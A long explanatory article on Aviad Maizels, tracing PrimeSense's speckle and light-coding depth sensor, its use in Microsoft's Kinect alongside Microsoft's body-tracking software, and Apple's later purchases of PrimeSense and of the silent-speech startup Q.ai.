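# Aviad Maizels: from PrimeSense and Face ID to Q.ai

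## Who Aviad Maizels is and what his two companies built

Aviad Maizels is an Israeli engineer and entrepreneur who co-founded two companies, PrimeSense and Q.ai, that Apple later bought. PrimeSense began in Tel Aviv in 2005 and made a sensor that measures distance. Microsoft built its technology into Kinect, the Xbox accessory that let people play games by moving their bodies, and Apple bought the company in 2013 for an estimated $350 million. In 2017 Apple introduced Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner's face. PrimeSense's depth sensing became a core component, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Apple Acquires Israeli Stealth AI Firm Q.ai*. Maizels founded Q.ai in 2022 with Yonatan Wexler and Avi Barliya, shortly after leaving Apple, according to Calcalist's *Apple acquires secretive Israeli AI startup Q.ai for $1.5 billion*. Q.ai worked largely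 in secret on ways for a device to understand whispered or soundless speech. Apple confirmed in January 2026 that it was buying Q.ai, for a price the press estimated at between $1.5 billion and nearly $2 billion.

### Education and army years

Maizels was 38 when the alumni magazine of the Weizmann Institute of Science profiled him in September 2014, so he was born in 1975 or 1976. He earned his first degree from the computer science faculty of the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, in 1998, according to a notice on the faculty's website, *Warm Congratulations to Aviad Maysles, a Graduate of the Faculty* (2026). The notice spells his surname both "Maysles" and "Mayles", so a search for "Maizels" can miss it.

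Maizels began studying part time at the Weizmann Institute in 2002, while still in military service, and finished his master's degree in 2005, according to Weizmann Magazine's *Sixth sense* (2014). His supervisor was Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the widely used RSA encryption method, and Simon Litsyn of Tel Aviv University co-supervised his thesis. Maizels told the magazine that he took both men as role models because they could balance academic work with industry.

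The thesis was on error correction. Rudra's *Algorithmic Coding Theory* describes error-correcting codes as ways of adding redundancy to data so that a reader can recover the original after part of it is corrupted. A simple code sends each bit three times. To send a 1, the sender transmits 111, and if noise changes this to 101, the receiver takes a majority vote and still reads 1. This triples the length of the message, and much of the theory is a search for codes that give the same protection with less redundancy.

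Weizmann Magazine lists information theory among the fields that went into PrimeSense's sensor, but it does not connect the sensor to this thesis. Alexander Shpunt, one of the co-founders, came up with the initial design, according to Engadget's 2013 article *Life after Kinect*, which was based on interviews with the company. Maizels ran the business side.

Maizels worked in military research and development, where he met three of his four PrimeSense co-founders. Neither Engadget nor Weizmann Magazine names the unit. Engadget describes the founders' army service as mandatory, but Maizels probably served longer than the law required. Conscription for Israeli men lasted three years at the time, and he graduated in 1998, was still serving in 2002, and left around 2005.

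The two accounts also differ on what he did after the army. According to the magazine, he went to work in the Israeli technology industry, while Engadget reported that the founders left the army without jobs and decided to start their own company. He co-founded PrimeSense in the same year he received his master's degree, so any job in between must have been short.

Press reports in 2026 often introduced Maizels as PrimeSense's founder. Bloomberg's *Apple Buys Israeli AI Startup That Interprets Facial Movements* (2026) more accurately calls him "one of the creators". By 2013 he was the company's president, and Inon Beracha was chief executive. Globes' *Q.ai founders, employees share $1b from Apple exit* calls him "a shadowy figure" who has avoided the media since PrimeSense was sold, so most of his public statements about his aims date from 2013 and 2014, before Q.ai existed.

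### Distance, laser light and speckle

An ordinary photograph does not record distance. Each point on a camera's sensor collects light from one direction, so an object anywhere along that line appears at the same point. In an idealised camera, the width of an object's image is proportional to X/Z, where X is the object's real width and Z is its distance, so an object twice as wide and twice as far away produces an image of the same width. A toy car 10 centimetres long, half a metre from the lens, looks as long in the picture as a real car 4 metres long at 20 metres, because X/Z is 0.2 for both. People looking at the photograph can usually tell which is which from shadows, sharpness and what they know about cars.

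A depth map is an image that records the distance from the camera at each point. For a person on a sofa, it might contain 1.8 metres at the knees, 2.2 at the chest and 3 at the wall behind. A program can then separate the person from the room by keeping everything nearer than 2.5 metres, even if the shirt and wall are the same grey. This makes it much easier for a games console to follow a player's arms. The map contains only the distance to the nearest surface at each point, so a hand behind a cushion is missing from it. Hair is also difficult, because one point may cover both a few strands and the wall behind them.

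A depth map requires information that a single photograph lacks. A second camera at a different position can provide it, and so can light that the device sends out. PrimeSense's sensor lit the scene with near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. An image sensor picked up the reflected light, and algorithms used it to calculate distances.

Laser light is useful for this kind of measurement and also matters in Q.ai's patents. A laser gives off waves of nearly a single length that stay in step with one another, a property called coherence, whereas a light bulb gives off waves of many lengths that are out of step.

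Because the light is coherent, the red spot looks grainy when the lecturer points at a painted wall. This pattern of bright and dark grains is called speckle. Even paint that feels smooth has bumps larger than a wavelength of light, which is less than a thousandth of a millimetre, so waves that bounce off neighbouring bumps travel slightly different distances to the eye. They add up to a bright grain where they arrive in step and cancel to leave a dark one where they don't.

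The waves add up like the steps of a random walk. Each wave is like an arrow pointing in a random direction, and many arrows laid end to end may finish far from the start or almost back at it. For ideal speckle in polarised light, the chance that a point is brighter than I is e^(−I/M), where M is the average brightness. About 14 per cent of points are therefore more than twice as bright as the average, and nearly 10 per cent are less than a tenth as bright. A camera can easily detect this contrast.

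When light scattered by one rough surface falls on another, the grains on the second surface have an average width of about λz/L, where λ is the wavelength, z is the distance between the surfaces and L is the width of the lit patch on the first. For example, red light with a wavelength of 650 nanometres, scattered from a spot 2 millimetres wide, makes grains about 0.65 millimetres wide on a screen 2 metres away.

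Speckle looks random but stays fixed as long as nothing in the setup moves, which makes two different measurements possible. In one, an engineer shines a laser through a diffuser, a rough piece of glass or plastic, to project a speckle pattern over a room. Objects in the room shift the pattern, and their shape can be calculated from those shifts. Measuring shape with a known projected pattern is called structured light, and PrimeSense's method is one example.

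An engineer can also keep the laser still and watch the speckle that the lit surface itself forms, called secondary speckle. When parts of that surface shift relative to one another, even by a fraction of a wavelength, the paths of the light waves change, and so do the grains of the speckle. A cheek movement far too small to notice in an ordinary video can therefore visibly change the speckle that the skin forms. Q.ai's patented inventions include a head-mounted system that uses a laser beam to detect subtle muscle movements, according to the Technion notice.

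### Speech without sound

Those movements matter because people make them when they talk, whether or not any sound comes out. Silent speech means forming words with the face and mouth without making a sound. In *Tiny tooth clip lets you talk to AI without saying a word*, an article about a sensor developed at ETH Zurich that clips onto a molar, Kardoudi (2026) gives the example of a parent who has spent an hour getting a baby to sleep and wants the voice assistant to turn off the living-room light. Saying the command aloud could wake the child, but a device that reads silent speech would let the parent mouth it.

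Whispering and imagined speech are easy to confuse with this. A whisper makes sound that a good enough microphone can pick up, because breath still rushes through the throat and mouth although the vocal cords do not vibrate. Imagined speech, the voice in which people talk to themselves in their heads, involves no deliberate movement of the mouth. Apple has described Q.ai's work as helping devices to understand whispered speech and improving audio in difficult surroundings. One of the patent applications goes further and uses what it calls "facial skin micromovements" to detect words that a person mouths or speaks, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, a South African news site. Neither the work Apple described nor the method in that application reads imagined speech.

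Mouthed words are hard for a machine to recognise for the same reason they are hard to lip-read. The English words "pat", "bat" and "mat" look much the same on the lips, and much of the tongue's movement is hidden. Researchers have tried many ways to capture what the lips don't show. *Silent Speech Interfaces in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic review, covers electrodes on the scalp, sensors inside the mouth and earphones that detect changes in the shape of the ear canal. Electromagnetic articulography, one of the most precise methods, tracks small coils inside the mouth to within less than a millimetre, but the coils' wires confine it to the laboratory. A sensor that worked on the skin from outside the mouth would avoid the need for coils and wires inside it, provided that the skin carries enough of the information.

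### The aim of making technology disappear

A camera for video games and a reader of silent speech seem to have little in common, but they are usually linked by an idea Maizels discussed in 2013. "The world should aspire to not see technology in front of them," he told Engadget, holding up his own Nokia phone. He complained that people still had their thumbs on phones when they should be able to get things done without thinking about the technology. He repeatedly cited the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov as an inspiration.

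His co-founders shared the idea. Tamir Berliner, who worked on PrimeSense's software, told the same interviewer about a younger brother who, at five, asked him to write the title of a cartoon episode on a blank video cassette, sure that the machine would then play it. Berliner thought technology should work the way the boy expected, by understanding what a person wants, whereas a mouse and keyboard only pass on instructions.

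A year later, after PrimeSense had been sold, Maizels told Weizmann Magazine that every interface eventually has to support so many operations that it becomes too complicated to use, and then someone replaces it. He called this "the interface crisis". His examples were Apple's iPhone and Nintendo's Wii console, whose motion-sensing remote arrived when game controllers had become crowded with buttons.

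The language of 2026 is strikingly similar. GV, the venture capital firm formerly named Google Ventures, co-led Q.ai's first funding round and marked the company's sale with a post titled *Making Technology Disappear*. In it, GV argues that people have spent decades learning the machine's language, first by typing, then by clicking and swiping, and that the machine is now learning to understand people. GV ends by asking what will happen when the computer "disappears" into daily life. Calcalist's *We sped research that should have taken 20 years* includes nearly the same sentence, but as a quotation from GV's managing partner, Tom Hulme, so it isn't an independent view.

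Another Q.ai backer, Eden Shochat of the Israeli fund Aleph, instead saw Maizels himself as the link between the two companies. In 2009 Shochat had watched a PrimeSense demonstration that tracked a person's whole skeleton in real time, and had thought it was a mock-up. Globes' *Q.ai* quotes the lesson he drew: "When someone makes science fiction real once, bet on them doing it again." That reason for backing Maizels would have applied just as well if Q.ai had been building something unrelated to interfaces.

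Kleiner Perkins, which helped to lead the next round in 2023, had described a more ambitious aim than a computer that disappears. In *Celebrating Q*, Hamid (2026) published an extract from the firm's investment memo of that time, which traces input devices from keyboards through touchscreens and voice recognition to one that "taps into our thoughts". The appeal of such a device is that it could carry information between person and computer faster than speech or typing. The quoted phrase is loose, however, because the technology, going by the patents, depends on movements of the face, and a user would still have to form the words. The firm wrote the memo before anyone knew that Apple would buy the company, which makes it stronger evidence in that respect than GV's post and Shochat's recollections, although Hamid chose the extract afterwards.

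The continuity between the two companies is therefore partly the investors' framing. Maizels did describe the aim in 2013, nine years before Q.ai, and a device that reads mouthed commands would plainly serve it. But the people who linked the two companies had invested in Q.ai and were celebrating its sale. GV also credits Apple with mastery of the "invisible interface", so the theme suits the buyer as well as the founder. In his own statement for the announcement, carried by TechCentral, Maizels spoke of pushing boundaries and of bringing "these experiences to people everywhere", but did not mention technology that people no longer notice.

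## 2005–2006: PrimeSense is founded and measures depth with a projected pattern

In 2005, Maizels brought four people together to "come up with the next big thing", as he later told Engadget. Ophir Sharon, Dima Rais and Tamir Berliner were colleagues he had met in military research, and Alexander Shpunt was a friend of a friend. The research was for Israel's military intelligence service, according to Goldenberg's *Kinect's Israeli partner sees a remoteless world* (2010), an Associated Press article.

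Most of the five played video games and thought that games had stopped changing, with each new one repeating a similar story and similar actions. They wondered what would happen if a player could swing an empty hand as though it held a sword, or dodge a bullet by ducking. For that, a machine would have to see the player. They named the company PrimeSense because they considered sight the most important sense that people and machines share.

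Weizmann Magazine dates the founding to late 2005. Engadget's chronology puts it around August, about a month before the first prototypes were ready. Late that year the founders rented their first rooms, in a Tel Aviv office building, which may explain the later date.

Sharon and Shpunt handled the hardware, and Shpunt and Rais handled the physics and algorithms. Rais and Berliner wrote software with Ziv Hendel, who joined in early 2006 and also prepared demonstrations with Berliner. Maizels managed the business.

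Sources differ on who counts as a founder of PrimeSense. Engadget names Maizels, Shpunt, Sharon, Rais and Berliner, and adds that Berliner regards Hendel as an honorary sixth. Goldenberg mentions only Maizels and Shpunt, while OurCrowd, an investment firm, lists Maizels, Shpunt and Michael Shpigelmacher. The evidence is strongest for Engadget's five, because Globes' *3D imaging co Prime Sense raises $9m* named the same people in August 2006, when the company had no product and nobody could gain much from being credited as a founder.

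### Prototypes and first investors

The September prototypes worked only at short range. By December the founders had a "full-body" version that tracked a whole person from a few feet away. Friends and colleagues lent some of the parts, and the founders bought others with the little money they had. In their demonstrations, figures on a screen danced and played the piano in step with a real person, and players steered a skateboard or a car with their bodies.

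PrimeSense's early investors included Gemini and Genesis Partners, two venture capital firms from Herzliya. According to Engadget, they offered a bridge loan, short-term money meant to last until a company's next funding round. Berliner recalled that each time the investors visited, the team had to show them a demonstration far better than the previous week's.

Gemini and Genesis then led a $9 million round, which PrimeSense announced in August 2006. Globes called it the first financing round and said it followed a seed round, which may be the loan that Engadget describes. Israeli investors at the time preferred security, business software and internet companies. Avi Hasson, a partner at Gemini, told Globes that the investment was far outside the firm's usual range and that many others in the field had failed.

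By then PrimeSense had 12 employees, an office in Herzliya and an experienced chief executive, Inon Beracha. Its chair was Orna Berry, a former chief scientist of Israel. The company was still secretive, and its website playfully displayed formulae and software code in mirror image.

### The patent of 2005

The idea behind the sensor may be older than the company. *Method and system for object reconstruction* (Zalevsky, Shpunt and colleagues, 2013) claims priority from two provisional applications, preliminary filings that fix a date for an invention, made on 30 March and 11 October 2005. The patent's front page lists only the October filing, but the inventors filed the full application on 14 March 2006, just within the twelve months an applicant normally has to build on an earlier filing like the one from March. If the March filing already contained the main idea, the founders had a method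 about five months before they formed PrimeSense, and Engadget's story of a group that first asked what to build simplifies what happened a little.

The patent has four inventors: Shpunt, Maizels, and two academics from outside the founding group, Zeev Zalevsky of Bar-Ilan University and Javier Garcia of the University of Valencia. Maizels's name is again hard to search for, because it is spelled "Malzels" in the American patent and "Maziels" on the University of Valencia's *Patents* page. Under American law, an inventor must have helped conceive at least one of a patent's claims. On paper, Maizels therefore contributed to the technology as well as the business, although the patent doesn't show which part was his.

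Random patterns were already in use before 2005. Goldenberg notes that Shpunt built on other people's work on speckle, and the patent cites a 1998 conference paper, "Real-time 3D Topography by Speckle Image Correlation". The inventors offered a cheap way to measure depth with one fixed camera and one picture, fast enough for a moving person.

They explain why existing methods did not suit them. Two ordinary cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, but they need visible detail to compare, and a blank wall has none. A laser line can sweep across an object and trace its shape, but the sweep takes time, and the result is distorted if the object moves. Other systems project several coded patterns one after another, which has the same drawback. A regular grid needs only one picture, but the distance is ambiguous because the grid lines look alike.

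The new method shines a laser through a diffuser, such as ground glass, to project a random speckle pattern over the scene. A camera beside the laser first photographs the pattern on a flat surface at a known distance. The system stores this picture as its reference and needs to take it only once.

When a person or an object enters the scene, the camera takes another picture. Each patch of the pattern that lands on the new surface has moved sideways by an amount that depends on how far away the surface is. To measure the movement at one point, a program takes a small window around it, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and slides it over the reference picture until the grains line up best. A formula then converts the offset at the best match into a distance. Repeating this across the picture produces a depth map.

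Searching the whole reference picture for every window would be slow. If the camera and the laser are level with each other, the pattern moves almost entirely sideways, so the program can search only a strip a few pixels high. Zalevsky and colleagues reduce the work further by region growing. The program chooses a point at random and searches the strip for its shift. Neighbouring points on the same object usually lie at almost the same distance, so for each neighbour the program tries only five positions: the shift it has just found, and one pixel to the left, to the right, above and below. If the match is good, the neighbour joins the region and the program moves on to that point's neighbours. Otherwise, it marks an edge, such as where a sleeve ends and the wall behind it begins.

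Speckle grains look the same size in the camera's picture whether they fall on a near or a far object, so a far object can still be matched with a nearer reference. The grains themselves grow with distance, and those 3 millimetres wide on a wall 2 metres away would be 6 millimetres wide at 4 metres. But the camera stands next to the laser and shows anything twice as far away at half the size, which cancels the growth.

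Secondary speckle, which Q.ai's patents later depend on, is only noise here. The inventors reduce its effect by using a camera lens much wider than the laser's spot on the glass, which keeps the unwanted grains far smaller than the projected ones.

They tried the method on a coffee cup, a hand, a tilted board, a basketball and a toy elephant, and obtained depth maps at video speed. They used the dimensions of their equipment to calculate a depth resolution of 15 millimetres at about 2 metres, but did not compare the depth maps with the true shapes of the objects.

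### From shift to distance

The formula that turns a shift into a distance comes from triangulation, and a torch and a camera are enough to derive it. Put them side by side, a distance b apart, and point both straight ahead at a wall. The torch's spot always lands b to the side of the point at which the camera is aimed, however far away the wall is. An object's position in a picture depends on X/Z, its sideways position divided by its distance, so the spot appears at

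f × b / Z

from the centre of the picture. Here Z is the distance to the wall and f is the focal length of the camera, measured in pixels. As the wall comes closer, the spot moves away from the centre.

A projector also sends out light at an angle. A ray that drifts sideways by m metres for every metre it travels lands at b + mZ, and the camera shows it at f(b + mZ)/Z, which equals fb/Z + fm. The second term doesn't change with distance. Every feature of the pattern therefore has its own fixed starting position in the picture, fm, and moves from there by the same amount, called the disparity:

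disparity = focal length × baseline ÷ distance

The baseline is the gap b between projector and camera.

The reference picture spares the system from having to know each starting position. If the reference surface stood at distance Z₀, subtracting one picture from the other removes fm, and the shift that the program measures is

shift = fb/Z − fb/Z₀

A positive shift means that the object is nearer than the reference surface, and a negative one that it is farther away.

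*Operating Principles of Structured Light Depth Cameras* (Zanuttigh, 2016) lists a baseline of 75 millimetres and a focal length of about 585.6 pixels for the sensor that PrimeSense supplied for Kinect. That focal length is close to the 577 pixels or so calculated from the sensor's published field of view of 58 degrees across a picture 640 pixels wide. Disparity is focal length times baseline divided by distance, so it is about 22 pixels at 2 metres and 24.4 pixels for a hand held at 1.8 metres. If the reference surface was at 2 metres, the pattern on the hand has shifted by 2.4 pixels.

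The same step backwards changes the disparity less and less as a person moves away. A step from 2 metres to 2.1 moves the pattern by just over one pixel, while a step from 4 metres to 4.1 moves it by about a quarter of a pixel. For small changes, the error in distance is

error in distance = Z² / (fb) × error in disparity

so it grows with the square of the distance. Kurt Konolige and Patrick Mihelich, who reverse-engineered the Kinect sensor, concluded that it measured shifts to an eighth of a pixel. With that value the formula gives the following results.

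| Distance | Disparity | Smallest step in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 43.9 pixels | 3 mm |
| 2 m | 22.0 pixels | 11 mm |
| 3 m | 14.6 pixels | 26 mm |
| 4 m | 11.0 pixels | 46 mm |

Published specifications are consistent with the calculation. Electronic Design's *How Microsoft's PrimeSense-based Kinect Really Works* (2011) gives a depth resolution of 10 millimetres at 2 metres. Adi Berenson, a PrimeSense vice president, told Goldenberg that the sensor could distinguish differences of less than an inch at 7 feet. The formula gives about half an inch at that distance.

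All these figures describe the sensor's resolution, the smallest difference it can register, not its accuracy. If the whole pattern drifted by half a pixel, everything at 2 metres would appear about 4.5 centimetres too near or too far, even though the sensor could still register steps of 11 millimetres. Drift was a concern because the projected pattern changes slightly with the laser's temperature. Zanuttigh reports that PrimeSense's design used active cooling to keep the pattern steady.

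Matching the pattern to an eighth of a pixel let the company make the device smaller without losing depth resolution. The inventors' equipment had a baseline of 20 centimetres and a focal length equivalent to about 1,333 pixels. With the baseline in metres, the product of the two is 267, six times the Kinect value. By the same formula, if both systems had matched only to the nearest pixel, the resolution at 2 metres would have been 9 centimetres for the Kinect sensor and 1.5 for the inventors' equipment. Matching to an eighth of a pixel made the Kinect's resolution eight times finer, which more than made up the difference.

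### Light coding

PrimeSense called its commercial method "light coding". It kept the 2005 patent's stored reference picture and triangulation but replaced the random speckle with a designed pattern of dots. Neither PrimeSense nor Microsoft published the full design, so most of what outsiders know comes from patents and people who examined the device.

*Depth mapping using projected patterns*, a later PrimeSense patent by Freedman, Shpunt and colleagues, describes one way to make the change. They shine light through a transparency, like a photographic slide, that contains a pattern of spots, instead of scattering laser light at random. They recommend that no more than 1/e of the pattern's area, or 37 per cent, be brighter than average, and preferably less than a quarter or even a tenth. The upper limit matches ideal speckle, where the share of the area brighter than I is e^(−I/M), which equals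 1/e when I is the average brightness M. A designed pattern can concentrate the light into fewer, brighter spots than speckle does, which makes them easier to detect.

The Kinect pattern was close to the sparsest of those recommendations. Konolige and Mihelich found that 34,749 of its 313,335 possible dot positions were lit, or 11 per cent. According to Zanuttigh, the dots came from a laser shining through a diffractive optical element, a finely structured plate that splits one beam into many. This plate differs from the ground glass in the first patent and the slide in the second, although Zalevsky and colleagues had mentioned a holographically made surface as an alternative to the glass.

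The University of Valencia counts the 2005 patent as part of the portfolio included in Kinect and licensed to Microsoft. That is compatible with the change of pattern, because a company can license a group of patents without using every detail in each one. But Kinect is often described, including by Goldenberg, as projecting laser speckle, which fits the first patent better than the finished product.

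The laser worked at a wavelength between 800 and 900 nanometres, which ordinary silicon image sensors detect well, according to Laser Focus World's *Lasers bring gesture recognition to the home* (2011). Traditional grids of lines needed powerful lasers to show up clearly, whereas light coding worked well at an eye-safe level. Berenson said the hardware cost only a few tens of dollars. Cost had guided the design from the start, and Berliner told Engadget that the technology needed to be "cheap, and good enough".

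### Why the pattern must hardly repeat

Berenson told Laser Focus World that the code had "almost zero repetition across the scene". Repetition is a problem because the program identifies each patch of the pattern by its appearance. Suppose the projector cast identical stripes 10 pixels apart, with the reference surface at 2 metres. If the program measured a shift of 3 pixels, the true shift could be 3 pixels, 13 pixels, or 7 pixels in the other direction. The surface would then be at 1.76, 1.26 or 2.94 metres respectively, and the picture would not show which was right.

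The Kinect pattern consists of nine copies of one tile, arranged three by three. The program can still match patches correctly because it only has to distinguish between patches that could appear in the same place. Over the sensor's stated range of 0.8 to 3.5 metres, the disparity falls from about 55 pixels to 12.5, so a patch can move by at most about 42 pixels. Each tile is roughly a third of the picture wide, or about 210 pixels, so the next copy of a patch is too far away to be mistaken for the right one. Freedman and colleagues define their patterns as ones that do not resemble a shifted copy of themselves for any shift that can occur within the device's range.

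A patch also has to be large enough to be distinctive. About one position in nine is lit, so a 3-by-3-pixel window contains one dot on average and looks the same as thousands of others. A 9-by-9 window contains about nine dots, and Zanuttigh's analysis shows that this is enough to distinguish every patch in the pattern from the others it could be mistaken for.

Because the pattern in each window is unique, one picture is enough for a complete depth map. The alternative is to project a series of patterns and identify each point by its sequence of light and dark. Seven striped patterns can distinguish 128 (2⁷) columns, but the scene must stay still throughout. At 30 pictures a second, seven patterns take almost a quarter of a second, in which a hand moving at 1 metre a second travels 23 centimetres. In Zanuttigh's example from a later Intel camera that used changing patterns, a moving hand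 leaves a ghostly second hand in the depth map. PrimeSense's chip produced a new map 30 times a second, each independent of the last, which made it suitable for capturing people dancing in front of a television.

Using a window blurs fine detail. At 2 metres one pixel covers about 3.4 millimetres, so a window of 9 by 9 pixels covers a square about 3 centimetres wide, which is wider than a finger. A window at the edge of a hand also includes part of the background, and the program must find a single shift for both, so outlines come out jagged. Arms and legs were easy to follow across a living room, but separate fingers were much harder.

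### Sunlight, shiny surfaces and shadows

Sunlight contains a lot of near-infrared light. A filter in front of the camera blocks wavelengths other than the laser's, but sunlight at the laser's wavelengths still gets through. Where it is bright enough, the sensor's pixels reach their maximum value and the dots can't be seen, which leaves a hole in the depth map. Weaker sunlight also interferes somewhat, because it makes the new picture differ from the stored reference.

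A second camera would help here, since both cameras would record the same sunlight and surface markings. Zanuttigh compared the two arrangements in a simulation of PrimeSense's pattern on a flat wall covered with a photograph. The single-camera version made more errors, especially at noise levels typical of real cameras. PrimeSense still used a single infrared camera, in keeping with Berliner's rule about cost.

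The method also relies on surfaces that scatter light in all directions. A painted wall does this, so the camera can detect each dot from any position in front of it. A polished table or a mirror reflects a dot mostly in one direction, which usually misses the camera. If the reflection reaches the lens, glare may hide the pattern, or the reflection may carry dots from another object, which then appears to lie behind the mirror. Some dark materials absorb near-infrared light and return too little of the pattern to match, though visible colour is only a rough guide to which materials do this.

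A device that projects from one place and photographs from another cannot avoid shadows. The camera sees part of the wall behind a person that the projector's dots don't reach, and the program has nothing to match there. For a baseline b, a person's edge at distance Z₁ and a wall at Z₂, the strip without dots is b(Z₂ − Z₁)/Z₁ wide. A player 1.5 metres from the Kinect sensor, with a wall at 3 metres, leaves a 7.5-centimetre gap down one side. With the inventors' 20-centimetre baseline, the gap would be 20 centimetres. A longer baseline makes distance measurements more precise but hides more of the scene, so by shortening it PrimeSense lost some precision but got smaller shadows and a smaller box.

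## 2006–2013: Kinect, the break with Microsoft and the first sale to Apple

In March 2006 Maizels and some of his co-founders took an early prototype to the Game Developers Conference, a trade show in California, to look for a business partner. They had never been before and could afford only what Maizels later called a "garbage hotel". According to Engadget, they impressed enough people there to get a meeting with Microsoft in May at E3, another games trade show. The prototype was a white plastic box containing a colour camera, an infrared camera, a light source and PrimeSense's chip. Those who saw it included Alex Kipman, who was looking for new technology for Microsoft's Xbox 360 console. Maizels recalled that Kipman thought it "the best thing he'd seen in a long time".

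Microsoft took more than two years to commit after this meeting, which Engadget treats as the start of Kinect. In November 2006 Nintendo released the Wii, whose players swing a handheld remote, and the PrimeSense team was "terrified". The team feared that players would lose interest in moving about if the Wii was dull, or might want nothing more if it was good. Microsoft considered making its own motion controller. It approved a depth-camera project only in late 2008, after Kipman's team had built demonstrations in which software followed a player's whole body.

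PrimeSense was also talking to other companies. In June 2008 a journalist sat next to Inon Beracha, the chief executive, on a flight to San Francisco, and later described their conversation in Cult of Mac's *How Apple Almost Got Microsoft's Kinect Game Controller*. Beracha told him that Apple was the first company he and the engineers had thought of, but that his several meetings there had gone badly. Apple wanted him to sign a stack of restrictive legal agreements, and he believed he could sell the technology to anyone. "Apple is a pain in the ass," he said. The headline overstates how close Apple came to a deal, since these were only early meetings. But if the journalist remembered the conversation correctly, Apple knew about the sensor at least five years before it bought the company.

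At E3 in June 2009, Microsoft presented "Project Natal", named after Kipman's birthplace in Brazil, and said it had built the system in house. It did not officially name PrimeSense as a supplier until 31 March 2010. The product went on sale that November as Kinect.

### What PrimeSense supplied and what Microsoft built

In a joint announcement with Microsoft, *PrimeSense Supplies 3-D-Sensing Technology to "Project Natal" for Xbox 360* (2010), Maizels said that Xbox engineers had developed the sensor from PrimeSense's "reference design". This is a working example that a chip company gives its customers so they can build their own products around the chip. PrimeSense's chip, the PS1080, turned the infrared camera's pictures into depth maps.

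Aaron Greenberg, an Xbox product manager, put it differently in Engadget's *PrimeSense 3D-sensing tech licensed for Project Natal* (2010). He said the two companies had worked closely on the depth-sensing component, but that Microsoft was "fully responsible for the design and development" of the whole sensor, including its cameras, microphones and software. The two statements are compatible if PrimeSense provided the method, the chip and the example, and Microsoft engineered the product. Greenberg's wording makes PrimeSense's share sound smaller than it was, since Kinect used PrimeSense's method of measuring depth.

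Some press reports instead give PrimeSense too much credit. Globes' *Apple buys Israel's PrimeSense for $350m* (2013) reports that Microsoft took both hardware and software from PrimeSense. PrimeSense wrote its own tracking software, called NiTE, but Kinect used Microsoft's program to track players' bodies.

According to *Key Developments in Human Pose Estimation for Kinect* (Kohli and Shotton, 2012), the Xbox team telephoned Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, in the summer of 2008. The team already had a program that could follow a player from one depth map to the next, but the player had to begin in a set pose, and the program usually lost track after a few frames. The team wanted a program that could find the body independently in each depth map, using only a fraction of the console's computing power.

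The researchers' solution was to label every pixel of the player with a part of the body. Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues, in *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, used 31 parts, such as the left hand and the right knee. To decide which part a pixel x belongs to, the program compares the depth at two other points:

d(x + u/d(x)) − d(x + v/d(x))

Here d is the depth at a pixel, and u and v are offsets that set the direction and distance to look from x. Dividing them by the depth at x keeps each offset the same physical size wherever the player stands. With Kinect's focal length, a point 30 centimetres above x is about 88 pixels away in the image when the player is 2 metres from the camera, and 59 pixels away at 3 metres.

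For example, the two points might be x itself and a point 30 centimetres above it. If x is on top of the player's head, the higher point falls on the background, which the program treats as very far away, so the difference is large. If x is on the chest, the higher point is still on the player and the difference is small. One comparison gives little information about which body part x is on, so the program arranges many in a decision tree, in which each result determines the next comparison. After about 20 steps it reaches a list of probabilities, perhaps 80 per cent for the left hand and 15 per cent for the left wrist. The program averages the lists from three trees.

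The program then finds where pixels with the same label cluster and puts a joint there. The camera measures only the surface of the body, so the program moves each joint back by a few centimetres. All this took less than 5 milliseconds on the Xbox 360's graphics chip, fast enough for 200 depth maps a second, while the sensor delivered 30.

A training program chose the comparisons, using artificial depth maps in which the correct label of every pixel was known. To make these maps, the researchers recorded about 500,000 frames of people dancing, kicking, driving and so on, selected 100,000 distinct poses, and applied them to 15 computer models of bodies of different shapes and sizes. The program tried random comparisons and kept those that best separated one body part from another. Training three trees on a million images took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores.

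The approach suited a depth sensor particularly well because a depth map doesn't record colour or texture. These vary so much across clothes, hair and skin that artificial photographs of people are hard to make realistic. But labelling pixels can't locate a joint when the body part around it is hidden, as Kohli and Shotton acknowledge, so a later stage used the proportions of the skeleton and the player's recent movements to complete the figure.

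This division of the work made PrimeSense easier to replace. Microsoft's software needed depth maps, but they did not have to come from a projected pattern, so Microsoft could switch to a different kind of sensor and keep much of what it had learned about tracking people.

### Kinect's sales

Microsoft sold a million Kinects in ten days and expected to reach 5 million by the end of the year, according to its *Kinect for Xbox 360 Hits Million Mark in Just 10 Days* (2010). Scoop's *10 Million Kinect Sensors and more than 10 Mil Games Sold* puts sales at 8 million in the first 60 days, from 4 November 2010 to 3 January 2011, which Guinness World Records recognised as the fastest start for any consumer electronics device. The total reached 10 million by March 2011. GeekWire reported 18 million by January 2012 and 24 million by February 2013, when about a third of Xbox 360 consoles had one.

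Kinect sales slowed. Microsoft sold about 8 million Kinects in the first two months, 10 million in the next year and 6 million in the year after that. Maizels told Engadget in 2013 that players seemed to have split into "two camps", hardcore gamers and people who played Kinect, and that the industry should cater to both.

PrimeSense and Microsoft kept the terms of their deal secret. Globes' *Microsoft names Israel's PrimeSense as Project Natal partner* estimated in March 2010 that PrimeSense would earn a few dollars per device. In 2013 Globes put its total income from Xbox 360 sales at almost $200 million, or about $8 for each of 24 million Kinects, but questioned how much of that was profit. PrimeSense designed chips but had no factory, so if it supplied the chips itself, part of the money went to the companies that made them.

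The success attracted investors. By March 2010 PrimeSense had raised about $30 million and thought it would need no more venture capital. Less than a year later it took $50 million in a round led by Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. Beracha said in Globes' *Gesture recognition co PrimeSense raises $50m* (2011) that the company was profitable and wanted the money to grow, for example through acquisitions. Maizels added that PrimeSense was constantly getting offers to buy it, but "we don't intend to be easily sold."

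### Asus, robots and OpenNI

By the end of 2010 PrimeSense was looking for customers beyond Microsoft. Asus, the Taiwanese computer maker, used the same sensor technology in the Xtion Pro, a device for personal computers. Eedoo, a Beijing company making an entertainment console for China, tried a rival kind of depth camera before choosing PrimeSense's.

In November 2010 PrimeSense founded a non-profit organisation called OpenNI, short for Open Natural Interaction, with the robotics company Willow Garage and a motion-gaming start-up, Side-Kick. OpenNI gave programmers a common way to get data from depth sensors, so they did not have to start again for each new device. PrimeSense also offered NiTE, software that recognised people and gestures, as a free download. It released NiTE only in compiled form, which programmers could run but not alter, although Engadget calls it open source.

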